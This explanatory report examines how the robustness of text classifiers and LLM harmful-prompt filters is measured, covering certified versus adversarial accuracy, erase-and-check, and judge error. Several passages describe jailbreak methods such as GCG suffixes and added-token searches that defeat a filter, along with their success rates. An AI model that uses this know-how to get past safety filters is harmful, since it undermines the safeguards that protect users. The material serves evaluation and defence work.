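| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 92% | 86% |
| Adversarial accuracy | 62% | 48% |
| Certified accuracy | 20% | 41% |
| Undecided | 42% | 7% |

Model A looks better under attack, and model B has the better certificate. Robust accuracy is between 20% and 62% for A and between 41% and 48% for B. Subtracting the limits gives

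20 − 48 ≤ robust accuracy of A − robust accuracy of B ≤ 62 − 41

so A could be anywhere from 28 points worse to 21 points better. Running both models on the same texts doesn't narrow this range, because each undecided text could turn out either way for either model.

On these texts, the evaluator can prove that one model is more robust than the other only if its certified accuracy is higher than the other's adversarial accuracy. A stronger attack would show that B is more robust if it cut A's adversarial accuracy to 39%, and a better proof would show that A is more robust if it raised A's certified accuracy to 50%.

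Two networks can sometimes be ranked by robustness even when one has a wide gap between its adversarial and certified accuracy. Jia and colleagues' attention network had a gap of 69 points on SNLI after training on reworded copies. Its adversarial accuracy was still lower than the certified accuracy of the same design after certified training, so the network with certified training was more robust on the examples tested.

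A buyer may also have to choose between the models before anyone can rank them. Model B is the cautious choice because it is guaranteed to withstand the permitted changes on 41% of the texts, compared with 20% for model A, though these figures are not evidence that B is more robust.

### What a report should state

Adversarial accuracy and certified robustness can be compared only if both are computed for the same model, texts and perturbation set, so a report has to identify all three. Identifying the perturbation set means stating the source of the substitute words, any similarity thresholds and the largest number of words that may change.

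An evaluation should also report the attack budget behind its adversarial accuracy: the search method, the number of queries and whether the attacker knew about the defence. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) recommend comparing attacks at equal budgets or equal success rates. A curve of adversarial accuracy against queries would be more useful than a single figure. If the curve is still falling when the budget runs out, the measured accuracy is probably a loose upper limit on robust accuracy.

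Small differences in software also affect measured robustness. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG, an attack that adds a computer-chosen string to the prompt, against one version of Llama 3.1. The attack's success rate ranged from 71% to 85% across reasonable choices of prompt format, token filter and numerical precision.

A report should give the share of undecided texts as its own number, because readers otherwise tend to count those texts as either safe or broken. It should also give clean accuracy, because a model can narrow its gap by getting more unaltered texts wrong. For a filter, it should give accuracy on harmless and harmful texts separately, since a filter that blocks everything never misses an attack.

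Each percentage also has a sampling error. Beyer and colleagues report that common collections of harmful prompts contain only 100 to 500 examples. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. With an interval that wide, a difference between two models could easily go undetected. A certificate from smoothing should also be reported with its error rate.

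Finally, the report should state whether the certified system is the same as the deployed one. A smoothing certificate applies to the vote over many randomly altered copies of an input, not to a single run of the model. Smaller differences also matter, such as a new threshold or lower numerical precision. Prompt Guard 2 reads at most 512 word pieces, and Meta advises developers to split longer inputs into segments. Swapping in a synonym with an extra word piece can move the boundary between two segments, so a certificate for one segment does not necessarily cover the whole input.

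A usable summary for model A might read as follows. The model misclassified 80 of 1,000 unaltered texts. An attack limited to 2,000 queries per text and eight listed synonyms per word made it misclassify another 300. A proof covering the same synonyms certified 200 as robust, and the remaining 420 are undecided. The developer will deploy exactly the model that the evaluator tested.

### What official texts ask for

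NIST advises testing defences against strong attacks that adapt to them. It says that adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification have held up comparatively well, but that the first two reduce accuracy and the third takes a lot of computation. It also notes that attacks on text must preserve its meaning. However, NIST's document is a taxonomy rather than a test procedure, and its advice on adaptive attacks improves only the upper bound on robust accuracy.

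Article 15 of the EU AI Act legally requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers must declare accuracy levels and the metrics behind them and, where appropriate, take measures against inputs designed to make a model err. The article does not prescribe an attack, a perturbation set or a minimum score, so one provider could report an attack result as evidence of robustness while another reports a certificate for the same classifier.

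### A certified filter for harmful prompts

Under attack, a filter for harmful prompts only has to avoid mistaking a harmful prompt for a harmless one, since few people would disguise a harmless request as a harmful one. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) uses this to get a much simpler certificate than those against synonym substitution.

The erase-and-check procedure protects against text that an attacker adds to a harmful prompt. It runs a filter on the whole input and on shortened copies with up to d word pieces removed. If the filter flags any of them, the procedure labels the input harmful. If the filter flags a prompt P and an attacker adds at most d pieces to the end, one of the shortened copies is P itself, so the procedure must flag the longer prompt too. The filter's accuracy on unmodified harmful prompts is therefore the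 certified accuracy, and measuring it doesn't require running attacks or analyzing the filter's layers.

With a fine-tuned DistilBERT as the filter, the procedure had a certified accuracy of 100% on 120 harmful prompts and labelled about 98% of harmless prompts correctly. With Llama 2, which Kumar and colleagues had not trained for the task, certified accuracy was 92% on 520 prompts. As with smoothing, the certificate applies to the procedure around the model, not to the model itself. When the same DistilBERT was used alone, an automated search for text to add to the prompt cut its detection rate to zero with 12 word pieces.

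The number of filter runs depends on where the attacker may add text. The table shows this number for an input of 30 word pieces, calculated from the definition of each attack.

| Where the attacker may add text | Up to 6 pieces | Up to 20 pieces |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | 7 | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 166 | 411 |
| Scattered anywhere | 768,212 | About 1.05 billion |

In the experiments, DistilBERT took about 0.3 seconds per prompt for a single block of up to 30 pieces. The time rose from 0.32 seconds for two scattered pieces to 28 seconds for six.

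More checks also mean more chances of a false alarm. If each of 411 checks independently had a 0.1% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless text, the procedure would block 34% of harmless prompts. Kumar and colleagues avoided this by including shortened harmless prompts in DistilBERT's training data.

The 100% detection rate comes from only 120 prompts, so a true rate of 97% would still be compatible with it. The test prompts also came from AdvBench, as did the harmful prompts used for training and validation, while ChatGPT wrote the harmless ones. DistilBERT may therefore partly have learned to tell the two sources apart. Beyer and colleagues describe AdvBench prompts as highly repetitive and warn that training and testing on similar data makes a defence look more robust than it is.

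The certificate also does not cover word substitution. If an attacker changes a word in P, erasing the additions no longer recovers P, and the guarantee holds only if the filter also flags the changed prompt. Kumar and colleagues leave such changes to future work. A developer who wanted protection against both additions and substitutions would need to run the erasing procedure with a filter whose accuracy is certified against synonyms, and would therefore still have to certify a BERT-type model.

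### Why larger models are harder to test

For a film-review classifier, an error is a wrong label. In *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that errors are no longer this clear for general-purpose language models, because a harmful answer has no formal definition. Researchers also usually let an attacker write any input. Automated searches work poorly over so large a space, and people often find the best attacks. Companies also update their models without notice, which makes results hard to reproduce.

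Certified accuracy requires a perturbation set and a definition of a correct answer, and safety evaluations of generative models have neither. Measured accuracy under attack also becomes a less reliable upper bound on true robust accuracy. Anyone can confirm a successful attack on a classifier by checking the label, but an attack on a generative model usually counts as successful when another language model, the judge, rates the answer harmful. If that rating is wrong, the attack hasn't shown a fault, and measured accuracy can fall below the true value.

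Beyer and colleagues compared two common judges on about 5.3 million answers and found that their verdicts on particular attacks differed by up to 25%. Attacks that try many prompts benefit most from judge errors. If a judge has an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging each harmless answer, an attacker who collects 100 of them has a 63% chance of at least one apparent success. Beyer and colleagues recommend using several judges and having people check a sample of their verdicts.

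They also give the opposing argument that small tests and imperfect judges keep research affordable and can still detect a large enough effect despite the noise. Rando and colleagues acknowledge that newer models may be harder to attack in typical cases, but see little improvement in the worst case.

### Whether word substitution is too narrow a threat

Someone trying to misuse a chatbot can rewrite the request, surround it with other text, spread it over several messages or change its language, rather than stick to a list of eight synonyms. Kumar and colleagues point out that a malicious user doesn't have to hide the changes from a human reader, so the changes need not be subtle. Real attackers may not run an optimized search at all. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing detector in which the attackers used simple tricks such as cropping and blurring images. On this view, the gap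 between adversarial and certified accuracy measures uncertainty about an attack that hardly anyone would choose.

Rando and colleagues accept that small, bounded changes never fully modeled real attacks, and they treat robustness to such changes as necessary but not sufficient for security. They also argue that researchers who can't make progress on a precisely defined problem have little hope of solving a vaguer one. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) adds a scientific reason for such tests. People easily handle changes that reduce a model to guessing, so robustness measures progress that ordinary accuracy misses.

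The reply is strongest for successful attacks. An attacker with more freedom can still use every synonym on the list, so

robust accuracy against the freer attacker ≤ robust accuracy against synonyms ≤ adversarial accuracy against synonyms

If valid synonym swaps cut a filter's accuracy to 10%, its robust accuracy on the same texts is at most 10% against an attacker who can also make other edits. The result is more serious because the test allowed only synonym swaps.

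A robustness certificate for a set of synonyms also holds against an attacker who can use only some of them, but it guarantees nothing against one who can make other changes. For example, a prompt filter with 76% certified accuracy against listed synonyms could still miss every harmful request that someone rewrites from scratch.
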